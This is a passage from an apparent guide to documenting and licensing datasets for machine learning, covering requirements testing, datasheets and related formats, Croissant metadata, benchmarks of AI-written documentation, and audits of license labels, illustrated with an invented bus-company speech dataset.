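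Disagreements with different causes can look the same in the finished data but need different remedies. Suppose two people transcribe a recording from the bus dataset and write down different words. One of them may have made a typing error, which a second look will fix. The instructions may not say how to spell dialect words, in which case someone has to rewrite the instructions. A passing truck may have drowned out the speaker, and then no instructions will help. Or one transcriber may come from region A and find the accent hard to follow. If the team keeps one version without recording why the two differed, nobody can later find out which of these problems the dataset had, or how often.

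Instructions also change during the work, so the diary should show which version each batch of labels followed. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from companies and research organizations that work on self-driving cars. One said the team could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. Another said the rules were mostly improvised and changed as data was collected. Some companies, however, kept instructions under version control. The DARS templates by Peng and colleagues require every batch to carry the version number of its instructions.

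A good record also helps when a team has to start again. One of Orr and Crawford's interviewees had to do so after finding an error and struggled to recreate the original process. The team behind WorldStrat, a dataset of satellite images, published code that could regenerate the whole dataset. When the team found mistakes, it corrected the code and ran it again. This works well for data that a computer downloads and processes. The bus team could rerun its audio processing but not its recording sessions, so it depends more on written notes.

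### Testing against the stated requirements

In the testing report, the testers state whether anyone should use the data. The first questions in its template are whether the data is still needed and whether the requirements are still up to date, since either may have changed during the work. The testers then list each requirement they tested with the result and a link to the evidence. Requirements they did not test go in a separate list, with the reason. Some evidence lies outside the dataset. For example, the team has to keep the speakers' consent forms because the recordings can't show that the speakers agreed to take part.

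This part of the work is requirements testing, and ideally each test ends in a pass or a fail. The bus team has its 600 speakers, but only 132 of them (22%) come from region B, so the dataset fails the requirement for that region.

Thirty percent of 600 is 180, so the team seems to need 48 more people. But if it recruits 48 speakers from region B, the total rises to 648, and 180 of 648 is only 27.8%. To find the right number, call it x and add it to both the speakers from region B and the total:

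(132 + x) / (600 + x) = 0.3

Multiplying out gives 132 + x = 180 + 0.3x, so 0.7x = 48 and x is about 68.6. The team needs 69 new speakers, which brings it to 201 out of 669, or 30.04%. In general, the team can find the number needed by dividing the shortfall by one minus the target share, here 48 divided by 0.7. This number grows with the target, so if the team were 48 speakers short of a 50% share, it would need 96 more.

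The team could also reach 30% by dropping 160 speakers from region A, which would leave 132 out of 440. This would need no recruiting, but it would discard 3,200 recordings and violate the requirement for 600 speakers. Alternatively, the team could ask the company to lower the target to 20%, which the dataset already meets. That would be fitting the requirement to the data, unless the company had an independent reason to think 20% was enough.

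If a test can't end in a clear pass or fail, the requirement behind it may be vague. Kesper, Matoni and Hofmann (2026), in *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization*, tried turning written requirements into automatic checks on real data. They started with 55 statements that the German Digital Library had written about the catalog records it receives from museums and other institutions. Ten dropped out, six of them withdrawn in discussion. Of the remaining 45, 18 contained several conditions each, and splitting them brought the total to 74 requirements. The researchers could write checks for 69 of these.

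They then ran the checks on 25 files from the library. Thirty-eight checks found nothing wrong, and the other 31 found 245 problems. Eight subject experts also tried the software, and all managed to set up two checks of their own. The five requirements that the researchers could not fully automate concerned whether identifiers were unique across several files, whether a text was in a particular language, and whether a description referred to a particular object or only to a type of object.

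This is encouraging for teams that already have written requirements, because they can rerun the checks on every new delivery. However, Kesper and colleagues call the trial an initial feasibility study. It used a single requirements document, and its data were catalog records, not training examples for a model. It also does not show whether the library's records improved as a result.

In testing reports, teams commonly score label quality by how often their labelers agree, because this is easy to calculate. Harvey and colleagues point out that agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since labelers can all misunderstand the instructions in the same way. If all the bus team's transcribers came from region A, they might mishear the same words from region B and agree almost perfectly. The team could check for this by asking people from region B to review a sample.

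### Looking for harm nobody planned for

A dataset can meet all its requirements and still cause harm. In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and looks for harms that the requirements did not mention. These might include private information in the data, stereotypes about a group, embarrassing content, or ways to deliberately misuse the data.

In the bus example, an adversarial tester might listen to a sample of recordings and notice an echo in nearly all those from region B, because the team recorded everyone there in the same hall. A model could learn to recognize the echo and do well on the team's own tests, then fail with people who call from home. No requirement mentioned echoes, so a requirements test could not have found this. The team can then add a requirement that each region have recordings from several kinds of room.

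After a second round of work, the four records might contain these entries:

| Record | Entry in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Requirements specification | The 30% share stays as it was. New requirement: recordings from several kinds of room in each region. |
| Design document | Recruit 69 more speakers from region B through newspaper advertisements. Rejected: dropping 160 speakers from region A. Cost: 1,380 more recordings. |
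| Implementation diary | All 69 new speakers recorded at home, because of the echo in the hall. Two canceled and the team replaced them. |
| Testing report | First test: 132 of 600 from region B, fail. Second test: 201 of 669, pass. Known weakness: 132 speakers from region B still have the echo. |

Because of the report, the company has to decide deliberately whether to accept the weakness. It may release the dataset with a warning, because testers can check a model separately on the 69 speakers from region B whose recordings have no echo.

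Comparing results for different groups is a useful adversarial test. The IKEA dataset had too few women in its videos, only a quarter of the participants. Its makers found that an existing program for detecting body positions worked less well on the women than on the men. They suspected that the program had learned from images with too little variety in clothing, such as too few headscarves. Their dataset probably did not cause the fault, because the program came from elsewhere, but with so few women, an overall score would have partly hidden it.

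Sometimes the right decision is not to release a dataset. A member of the WorldStrat team told Orr and Crawford about an earlier project with satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur. The images could have been valuable to aid organizations, but an armed group could have used them to find targets, so the team never released the dataset. If the team had considered only the needs of aid workers, it might well have judged the dataset fit to release.

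Adversarial testing has no natural end, because nobody can list every possible harm. A result of "no problems found" is hard to interpret unless the testers also record what they tried. It also helps if the testers did not design the dataset, since designers tend to miss the problems they didn't think of the first time.

### Who pays for the records

Keeping these records takes the dataset's author time, while many of the benefits go to others. Practitioners learn what the data is good for, and data subjects may be spared some harm. The author gains mainly when something goes wrong or a colleague leaves. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* describes documentation as work that people see as optional and leave until last, when earlier decisions are hardest to recall.

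Even within a company, costs and benefits can fall on different people. One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that saving a few days on labeling had led to months of work on the model later. Another estimated that correcting labeling errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labeling properly in the first place. By that estimate, planning that adds 10% to the cost of labeling pays for itself if it saves the team from redoing about one label in 30. But a manager judged only on the labeling budget will still see the planning only as an added cost.

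These are individual recollections from one industry, and nobody measured the effects they describe. They also concern poor instructions and rushed work more than missing records, so they are fairly good evidence for spending time on requirements but weaker evidence for keeping a detailed diary. None of the recent studies followed a project that kept all four records or compared one with a similar project without them. The case for keeping all four still rests mostly on experience with software.

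The people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed recommended setting aside time and money for planning at the start, and reusing templates across projects. When a client orders a dataset, the client is the obvious party to pay for this work, because it will suffer if the data is wrong. The bus company, for example, could make the specification and the testing report part of the contract. A free research dataset often has no such client, so the researchers or their funder have to pay.

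Practitioners outside the organization may never see these records, which can contain names, costs, trade secrets and frank remarks not meant for publication. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* therefore separates internal documentation, which auditors may need, from a shorter public version for users. A team that has kept good internal records can write the public version, such as a datasheet, largely by selecting from them.

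### When a shorter record is enough

A student who photographs 200 leaves for a class exercise doesn't need four separate documents with separate owners. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* notes that a few people can share all the roles in a small project. The documents can likewise be combined. A single page can cover the purpose, the uses to avoid, the few requirements that can be tested, and the reason for not using an existing dataset. Below that, the team can keep a dated list of decisions, with a sentence explaining each, and add the test results at the end, including the failures.

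How much a team writes should depend on what could happen if the data is wrong and on who will rely on it. Team size is a poor guide, because two people can build a dataset that thousands will use. The short form is enough if the data describes no identifiable people, mistakes would do little harm, and the makers are the only users. If the team plans to release the dataset, or if errors could injure someone, it should write the full specification and testing report, though the diary can still be brief.

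Data about people also needs review by someone outside the project. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* recommends an ethics committee that includes at least one member from outside the organization and people who represent those in the data. A small team may not be able to set one up, but it can ask a few of the people concerned to look at its plan before it starts collecting data. In the bus example, the team could easily have talked to some callers from region B before recording 132 people in an echoing hall, and might have learned that these callers mostly phone from home or the bus stop.

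## Writing the documentation published with a dataset

Documentation published with a dataset has to serve strangers who may read it years later and have nobody to ask about it. A team writes its internal records for colleagues, so to turn them into published documentation, the team has to cut most of what it recorded and add the background its colleagues already knew.

### From internal records to a public document

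*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a draft standard from NIST, the United States standards agency. It recommends that organizations write partial records at milestones and later combine them into one document for release. It also recommends appointing someone to coordinate the work and having the people who collected, labeled or tested the data describe their own parts. It advises writers to focus on information that readers will want to act on.

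In the bus example, the diary entry for March 12 recorded that a partner center in region B had canceled its sessions. Strangers don't need the date or the name of the person who decided how to respond, but they do need to know that the team later found 69 more speakers through newspaper advertisements, because people who answer advertisements may differ from people who visit community centers. The team also has to explain things no colleague asked about, such as where the two regions are and how it assigned speakers to them.

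The people who choose what to leave out usually work for the organization that a frank document would embarrass. They could leave out any mention of the echo in the region B recordings by treating it as a technical detail. A colleague who checks the public document against the known weaknesses in the testing report would catch the omission.

### The seven parts of a datasheet

Gebru and colleagues took the name "datasheet" from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions for datasets fall into seven parts. Authors should read all the questions before collecting any data, because a question about consent is of little use after the data has been collected. They should then answer each part when they reach the corresponding stage of the work.

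| Part | Sample question, shortened | Where the bus team can find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the author create the dataset, and who paid for it? | Requirements specification |
| Composition | Is the dataset a sample of something larger, and is the sample representative? | Requirements specification, testing report |
| Collection | Who collected the data, and how much did they earn? | Implementation diary, payroll |
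| Processing | What did the author clean, label or remove? Is the raw data still available? | Implementation diary |
| Uses | For which tasks should nobody use the data? | Requirements specification, testing report |
| Distribution | Who can obtain a copy, and on what terms? | Contract with the bus company |
| Maintenance | Who will answer questions and correct errors? | Maintenance plan |

The motivation can explain figures that would otherwise mislead. About 30% of the speakers in the bus dataset come from region B because the company set that target, so the figure does not mean that 30% of the company's passengers live there.

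Under composition, authors describe what one instance is, what information is missing, whether anyone could identify the people in the data, and whether the dataset depends on outside resources. CommonPool's creators, for example, would have to answer that other websites host all its pictures.

If people consented to the collection, the datasheet should reproduce the exact words they agreed to and explain how they can withdraw. A practitioner can then judge whether consent "to improve our telephone service" covers a different use. Processing can also rule out uses. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text converted into a "bag of words", a list of the words with their counts. The word order is lost, so nobody can use the data for a task that depends on it unless the author has kept the original text.

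The uses section lists the tasks the data has already been used for and those it should not be used for. For the bus dataset, the prohibited uses would include identifying callers by voice. The distribution section gives the license and release date. The maintenance section names a contact and states whether corrections will appear and old versions will remain available.

Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage plain yes-or-no answers, but an author can still evade them. Suppose the bus team is answering the question about errors and sources of noise. A bad answer would be true but of no use to a practitioner: "Some recordings contain background noise, as is usual for speech data." A good answer would be: "Recordings of 132 of the 201 speakers from region B have an echo, because the team recorded these people in one hall. Recordings from region A have no echo, so a model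 may learn to recognize the echo instead of the accent. The speaker list shows who was in the hall. Tests on region B should use the other 69 speakers, who recorded at home."

Even a good datasheet is only the author's account of a dataset, and Gebru and colleagues did not intend it as proof of what the dataset contains. They wrote sample datasheets for a collection of face pictures and a collection of film reviews, which they chose largely because the creators had already documented them so well that most answers were easy to find. The samples therefore show what a finished datasheet looks like, but they give little indication of how hard it is to write one for an ordinary dataset.

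### When practitioners tried the questions

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 people at one large technology company to answer all the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. The participants included data scientists, software engineers and project managers. The researchers interviewed them before and after the exercise.

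Participants thought documentation was useful, especially for finding datasets and helping new colleagues get started, but they documented datasets haphazardly. They mostly recorded whether the company had approved a dataset for use, and gave less thought to whether anyone should use it and what might go wrong.

Many of their difficulties were practical. They did not know how much detail to give, and when they couldn't answer a question they usually did not ask a colleague. Some worked with data that arrived continuously and were unsure what counted as the dataset. They also struggled to take the perspective of someone who had never seen the data. The researchers were most surprised that participants did not connect the questions with their ethical purpose. For example, a person can report how many men and women a dataset contains without considering that a model might work worse for the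 smaller group.

From these interviews, Heger and colleagues derived seven design requirements for future documentation formats. These include practical guidance on how features of a dataset can cause harm and how to reduce it, more explicit prompts to reflect, integration with the tools people already use, and automatic adaptation to the kind of dataset. For instance, a team with a continuous stream of sensor readings would get different questions from a team with a finished collection of photographs.

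Heger and colleagues caution that their study did not evaluate datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once in a Word document, without the advice on when to answer each one. The participants had also already worked with their data, so the study could not show whether answering the questions earlier would have changed any decisions. Among these 14 participants, at least, careful wording was not enough to make people think about harm.

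### Shorter and more specialized formats

Other formats are narrower than the datasheet and are designed for a particular kind of data or reader. Data statements, which are for language datasets, describe who the speakers or writers are and which variety of a language they use, so that readers can judge whether a result is likely to hold for other people. The bus team would do well to write one, because an outsider can't tell the speakers' dialect, age or first language from "region B".

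The dataset nutrition label is modeled on the labels on food packaging and suits someone comparing many datasets. It summarizes a dataset's "ingredients" and anything unusual about them, and the second version adds alerts about license restrictions and possible harms. It is quick to read, but a reader who wants to know how a team recruited its speakers will probably need a longer document. Some questions in the second version come directly from datasheets.

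Data Cards, the structured summaries that Pushkarna and colleagues developed, suit large organizations where lawyers, managers and engineers all read about the same dataset. The questions in a Data Card come in three levels of detail, from a general overview down to the decisions and assumptions behind the data, so a manager can read just the overview while an engineer reads further.

Specialists have adapted datasheets for art, healthcare and energy. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres et al., 2026), a review of the literature on documentation tools, found that specialized ones gave a clearer picture of how to use them. But datasets documented in different ways are harder to compare. For a single public dataset, a datasheet with a one-page summary at the top is usually enough, plus a data statement if the data is language.

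### What software can read

People can read all these formats, but a program searching half a million datasets needs a more regular one. Croissant describes a dataset in a small file with named fields, such as "name", "license" and "url". The core fields also list the data files and describe how their contents are organized. With a Croissant file for the bus dataset, a program could find the recordings, match each one to its transcript, and tell from the file that a speaker's age is a number and the region is text. It could then load the data without anyone writing special code.

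*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 descriptive fields in the current version of the format. Ten belong to the core, and the other 20 belong to an extension for responsible AI, which covers topics such as how people collected and labeled the data, its limitations, and its likely effects on society. Hosting sites can fill in much of the core automatically from the data files, but the files rarely contain the information needed for the extension.

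A few fields in the extension are as regular as the core. One records whether the dataset contains synthetic data (data made by software), and another gives the addresses of the datasets it came from. If authors filled in the second consistently, a program could follow the addresses to trace a dataset's ancestors. But most of the extension is ordinary prose under standard headings. A simple program can find the paragraph on biases but cannot determine whether it describes an echo or a shortage of women. A language model can read the paragraph, but it can also read a datasheet.

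Croissant does little to preserve the reasons for decisions. The bus team considered dropping 160 speakers from region A and decided against it. The team could mention this in the field on data collection, but it would have to think to do so, and software could not separate the rejected option from the surrounding text. Even simple fields can be unclear. When Arda and colleagues had reviewers check the "publisher" field for 102 datasets, they could not agree whether it meant the hosting site, the place where the paper appeared, or the author's employer.

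### What conferences, hosting sites and the draft standard ask for

Dataset authors who want to publish at NeurIPS now have to use Croissant. The conference's track for datasets and evaluations already required a file with the core fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced in May 2026 that every dataset submission would also need a minimum set of responsible-AI fields. There are eight of these:

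- limitations
- biases
- personal or sensitive information
- use cases
- social impact
- whether the dataset contains synthetic data
- source datasets
- how the authors collected, labeled and processed the data

In the field on use cases, authors have to say what real-world concept the data is supposed to measure, give evidence that it does, and list uses for which they have no such evidence. NeurIPS's online form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, helps with the wording and includes a prompt for tasks that the dataset was not designed for. None of the eight fields covers the options that the authors rejected.

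Failure to answer may be grounds for rejection, and an invalid file can lead to rejection before review. NeurIPS offers a program that checks whether a file is valid and sufficiently complete, and whether the data loads. It would pass both the bus team's bad answer about background noise and the good one, so reviewers still have to judge the content.

Hosting sites require much less. The four that NeurIPS recommends, Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, produce a Croissant file automatically but leave the responsible-AI fields empty. Hugging Face also lets people publish models without any description. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found that 753,881 of the site's 2.3 million models, about a third, had no description in December 2025.

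NIST wrote its draft to reconcile the competing formats. Its *Extended Outline* (September 2025) observed that the many existing templates did not clearly agree with one another, and excluded the documentation of whole AI systems as not yet mature enough to standardize. Amironesei and Dunietz replaced the outline with a full draft in July 2026 and took comments until September 16. NIST plans to propose the final text to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which may change it, and any resulting standard would be voluntary.

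The draft has seven main fields for datasets:

| Field | Status in the basic template |
|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required |
| Intended use | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional |
| Dataset governance | Recommended |

An author could therefore comply by identifying the dataset without explaining how it was made. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the template loose so that it would fit any organization, and they added stricter sets of rules called profiles. Their default profile requires information on composition and provenance. It also requires a version number and release date if outsiders can obtain the data, and a description of any personal information the author knows it contains. It requires a risk analysis if someone has publicly traced harm to the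 dataset or a similar one. It recommends, but does not require, describing limitations that would not be obvious to a user.

They explain that they do not demand more because long documents are harder to understand and keep up to date, and some details would help attackers or expose the people in the data. These concerns are valid, but they also give a reluctant author respectable grounds for saying very little. In its present form, the basic template would do more to standardize headings than to make authors disclose information.

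### Writing by hand or generating the text

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they thought writing the answers makes dataset authors reflect on what they are doing while they can still change it. But the practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted automation wherever possible, partly to keep documentation current. The number of datasets is another reason to automate. According to Arda and colleagues, Hugging Face had more than 500,000 public datasets and gained over 32,000 a month in 2025.

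The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are partly concerned with different questions. A program can count speakers more reliably than a person can, and few people gain insight from counting. Reflection matters for questions such as who might suffer if the data is wrong, but even for these there is little evidence that writing by hand helps. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that when designers first proposed tools to encourage reflection, they had not shown that the tools made anyone more reflective. The 14 practitioners in 2022 wrote their answers by hand and still missed the ethical point of the questions, though they were documenting data that already existed.

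Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI can write dataset documentation. For CroissantMiner, Arda and colleagues collected 602 papers that describe datasets and asked AI systems to fill in all 30 Croissant fields from the text. An AI model drafted the reference answers, and 22 people checked the answers for 102 of the papers. The researchers compared systems on 88 of those 102 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole paper in one pass, scored highest, with 0.709 out of 1 overall, 0.752 on the core fields and 0.687 on the responsible-AI fields.

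Systems that divided the work into several steps did worse than the single pass, scoring between 0.566 and 0.652 with the same underlying model. They left blank 10.9% to 14.8% of the responsible-AI fields that the papers documented, compared with 2.4% for the single pass. One system kept long answers only if it could find a supporting quotation in the paper. This guards against invented answers, but that system missed the most fields.

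Made-up information was fairly rare. The people checking the first drafts found fault in 16.6% of their ratings. Of these faults, 43.0% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were information in the wrong field, and 9.7% were made-up information. The scores may be somewhat generous, however. The model that wrote the first drafts was closely related to the winning model, and Arda and colleagues found signs of a slight advantage for that model family. An AI judge also scored the long answers, usually more leniently than people when the two disagreed.

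*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, is a larger benchmark covering 2,541 models and datasets, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. AI models wrote reference cards from all three sources, while the systems under test wrote cards from the paper alone. AI judges rated a sample of 500 from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. The best of the ten models tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 for model cards and 4.30 for dataset cards. The lowest score for dataset cards was 3.06.

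All ten models did worse at documenting datasets than at documenting models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to papers that treat data as a side issue. The best model filled in 70.2% of the fields found in the reference cards for datasets. Averaged over all ten models, the share was above 70% for plainly stated matters such as performance, but below 50% for maintenance and ethical considerations. The ranking deserves some caution because the best model had also selected the passages on which the reference cards were based.

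Newer models are already stronger than most of those in either test and will probably leave fewer gaps, but they still can't find information that was never written down. In CroissantMiner, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no answer in the papers, and the correct response was to leave them empty. Both benchmarks measure how well a system finds and summarizes written information, so a perfect score on either would not mean that the system could explain choices an author never recorded.

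In the bus example, a generator with access to the original 600 speakers could find that too few were from region B, and might even detect the echo. If asked why so few were from region B, it might write that people there were reluctant to take part. That explanation would be plausible but wrong, because the partner center had canceled its sessions, and the error might discourage the next team from recruiting there. Comparing several AI drafts would not reliably expose the mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that three models' answers about ethical considerations agreed strongly, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject.

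The same generator could include the true reason if it were given the diary entry of March 12. Automating the public document therefore makes the internal records more valuable. Neither benchmark used such records, so how well AI would summarize them is still unmeasured. It would be sensible for software to fill in the facts it can compute, draft the rest from the team's records, and turn each empty field into a question for the author. Zhang and colleagues also recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. Checking is the weak point, because an author who receives a fluent draft the day before release has little reason to do the thinking that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

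### Why so many tools find so few users

People can choose from many formats for documenting a dataset. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 59 publications gathered by early 2025. Fifty-one of these proposed a tool, and 31 of the 51 appeared between 2022 and 2024. The reviewers nevertheless describe adoption as stagnant, and looked for explanations in how the tools' designers thought about documentation.

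Designers of documentation tools agreed that documentation should bring transparency and accountability, but not on how. Some wanted dataset authors to reflect, others wanted users to be able to inspect the data, and others wanted to repair a disorderly collection of files after the fact. Each aim leads to a different document, and designers seldom tested whether their documents achieved that aim. A manager deciding whether to spend staff time on one of these tools would find little evidence that it works.

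Few designers worked with the people who would use their tools. Thirty of the 51 proposals contain no mention of involving users or other affected people in the design. Ten designers or teams involved them, but only two built what they heard into the tool.

Designers also tended to assume that one person could find all the information. An engineer answering the datasheet question about pay, for example, may need payroll records or the accounts of an outside labeling firm. Engineers may also lack the training to answer questions about what might offend or endanger people. According to one source in the review, creating a template for FactSheets, a related format for AI systems, takes six to 24 hours. Automation can shift the work rather than eliminate it, because someone has to check the output.

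Finally, many designers left others to fit their tools into existing systems, and hoped that enthusiasts would do this. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that institutions should carry more of the burden. For instance, a company's contract with a labeling firm could require the firm to report what it pays, so that no engineer has to find out afterward.

These explanations are plausible, but they rest on what designers wrote. The reviewers did not study organizations that had considered a tool and rejected it, and they included only publications in English. Lack of reward could matter just as much. In a sample of 16 model descriptions on Hugging Face, Bajcsy and Keyrouz saw no relation between how elaborate a description's headings were and how often people downloaded the model. The sample is very small, was judged by eye, and covers models. But if datasets are similar, careful authors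 cannot count on attracting more users, and the main pressure to write documentation has to come from someone who can require it. NeurIPS can reject a paper and a client can withhold payment, but neither can require documentation from a person who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face for free.

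## Licensing a dataset and checking inherited rights

Someone who uploads a dataset for free may not have to document it, but users still need to know what they are allowed to do with it. Mahari, Chen and colleagues explain in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) that copyright automatically gives creators the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt their work. A license lets others do some of these things, usually on conditions. Most dataset authors pick a license written for software or creative works. Few of these licenses mention trained models, so practitioners have to guess what is allowed for the use they care about most.

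### What the main kinds of license allow

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the hundreds of licenses found on datasets, models and software by what each allows and requires. The table simplifies that scheme. "CC" stands for Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes licenses for texts, pictures and other creative works.

| Category | Examples | What others may do | Main condition |
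|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, CC BY | Use, change, share and sell | Credit the author and keep the notices |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | The same | Share adaptations on the same or compatible terms |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | The same | Share the whole derived work on the same terms, with its source code |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Use and share, and usually change | No commercial use |
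| Use-restricted | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Use for anything outside a list of banned purposes | Pass the bans on to the next user |
| None | No license file or label | Only what the law allows without permission | Ask the owner |

Copyleft licenses are similar to share-alike licenses but stricter. If a program includes copyleft code, the whole program normally has to use the copyleft license, whereas a share-alike component can often be combined with parts under other licenses. Copyleft also suits data poorly because it is hard to say what the source code of a collection of photographs would be. Authors can also combine conditions. For example, CC BY-NC-SA requires credit, forbids commercial use, and requires adaptations to carry the same license.

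A missing license usually means that the owner reserves all rights, though people often take it for permission. Others may then do only what a legal exception allows. In the United States, the main exception is fair use, which courts judge case by case. The European Union has no fair use rule but allows data mining under certain conditions, such as lawful access to the material.

Mahari and colleagues nevertheless argue that practitioners can often treat a dataset without a license as open to commercial use, because its author has imposed no conditions. This seems to conflict with their own explanation of copyright, in which creators hold exclusive rights from the start and do not lose them by staying silent. They add that the answer depends on the country and on how much risk a developer accepts. It is safer to write to the author, who may have forgotten to choose a license.

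### Licensing only what the author owns

Dataset authors can grant only the rights they hold. Mahari and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading test for language models. Its creators took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and hired workers to write over 100,000 questions about them. They could choose terms for the questions, but the paragraphs came from Wikipedia's contributors, who publish under a share-alike license. Similarly, CommonPool's creators could license the table they had compiled, but not the pictures it links to.

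Most developers seem to assume that they alone own their datasets, according to Mahari and colleagues. This can be wrong even in a small project. Suppose the bus team adds 500 clips from a university's dialect archive, which offers them under CC BY-NC. If the team publishes everything under CC BY, the license will be wrong for those clips, and a company that relies on it could infringe the university's copyright. The team could leave the clips out, ask the university for wider permission, or publish them in a separate folder under CC BY-NC. It still needs the speakers' consent, because privacy law applies no matter who owns the copyright.

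### Deciding what may happen to models

The author also has to decide what people may do with models they train on the data, such as whether a company may sell a model or only use it internally, and whether a model trained on share-alike data should be share-alike too. The Montreal Data License, which Misha Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets authors settle these questions explicitly. Its terms separate use of the data by itself from use of the data with a model. An author can allow people only to test a model on the data, or can also allow research, internal business use, selling the model's output, or selling the model.

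The bus company wants speech software to handle region B's accents better, so it benefits whenever a software maker trains on its recordings, even for profit. That is a good reason to choose a permissive license. But the company also wants to ban identifying callers by voice, which a permissive license doesn't do. Stating the ban in the datasheet would inform honest users but might not bind anyone. The company could instead choose a use-restricted license, or give the data only to people who sign an agreement.

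Restrictions tend to get lost once others build on the data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset whose license forbids commercial use and adaptations, and none of them carried the restriction. They also studied applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code with a use-restricted license. Of the 321 that declared a license, 314 dropped StarCoder's restrictions from their labels. The researchers advise owners who need compliance to add a contract or control access to the files. Both measures put off some legitimate users, and a small team may lack the time to enforce either.

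Whichever license dataset authors choose, they should publish its full text in a file with the data, along with a notice naming the copyright owner. They should also state which license covers the data and which covers any code, and list the source datasets with their terms. This takes perhaps an hour and can save every later practitioner from having to search for this information.

### How a practitioner can check

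Before using a dataset, or a model trained on one, a practitioner can work through five steps:

1. Find the full license text and save a dated copy. Check that the author attached it, and that it covers the data and not just the code.
2. List the upstream sources, then their sources, until the trail reaches original material or ends.
3. Write down each source's terms on commercial use, attribution and share-alike, and apply the strictest of each to the whole.
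4. Record every doubt, what the search found, and who decided to go ahead.
5. Get legal advice before selling or distributing anything that depends on an unresolved doubt.

Checking who attached the license matters because anyone can upload a copy of someone else's dataset and pick a license label for it. Mahari and colleagues also suspect that many wrong labels arose when contributors saw a license on a project's code and assumed it covered the dataset.

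The strictest-terms rule also comes from their study, which used it to classify datasets with several licenses. The rule works well for finding problems but does not always solve them. Suppose a practitioner wants to merge a CC BY-NC dataset with a CC BY-SA dataset. The share-alike terms require the merged version to carry CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use, but the owner of the non-commercial data never agreed to commercial use. No license for the merged dataset would satisfy both owners, so the practitioner has to keep the two apart, drop one, or ask for permission.

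Legal advice is expensive, so it helps to bring the lawyer a short list of specific questions. The lawyer will also need to know where people collected, labeled and downloaded the data, and where they trained and used the model, since a different country's law may apply at each step. Some practitioners can shift part of the risk to a supplier. Google Cloud, for example, has promised to cover certain copyright claims against its customers, but volunteers who publish a free model are unlikely to do the same.

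### The 21 datasets behind one model

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so software can find sentences with similar meanings. Jewitt and colleagues counted 1,656 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use it. The bus company might use it to match callers' questions to prepared answers. Its license label on Hugging Face is Apache-2.0, which would let the company do almost anything with the model.

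*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that the model's repository lacks the full license text, so the company finds a gap at the first check. It can read the standard Apache text elsewhere, but under that license, licensors give no warranty that they own the work or that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. If the label is wrong, the company will probably have to bear the loss itself.

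The company then lists the sources. The model's publisher has declared 21 training datasets, which is more than most publishers do. Jewitt and colleagues found that nine of them have no declared license and three have share-alike terms. The company still has to read the terms of the other nine. Under the strictest-terms rule, it has no permission for anything derived from the nine unlicensed datasets. The three share-alike datasets would require any adaptation to carry share-alike terms, which Apache-2.0 does not provide.

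Some of the nine missing licenses probably exist elsewhere, such as in a paper or on a project page. In 2023, Mahari and colleagues examined 1,289 datasets that had no license on Hugging Face and found one elsewhere for 894 of them, or 69%. About three-quarters of those licenses allowed commercial use. If the same rates held here, the company could probably find about six of the nine licenses in an afternoon, and one or two of the six would forbid commercial use. This is a rough estimate, since these datasets may differ from the ones in the study.

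If the company runs the model on its own servers, it gives no one a copy, and share-alike conditions generally apply only when someone shares an adaptation. The unlicensed datasets still pose a modest risk, which a manager could accept in writing. If the company wants to sell other bus operators a device containing the model, it should first see a lawyer or look for a model with clearer sources.

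### How often labels fail

Four audits have measured how reliable license labels are.

| Audit | What the researchers checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mahari and colleagues, 2023 | Labels for 1,858 text datasets against the licenses their authors chose | Hugging Face's label was in the right category for 35% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Whether the licenses of linked datasets, models and applications conflict | Conflicts in 17.5% of links from dataset to model and 35.5% from model to application |
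| *Permissive-Washing*, February 2026 | Files published with 1,015 permissively labeled datasets | 96.5% lack the full license text |
| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | Labels along 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application | 62.3% of chains include something with no declared license |

The same group at Queen's University in Canada carried out the three audits from 2025 and 2026 using similar methods, so the audits do not independently confirm one another.

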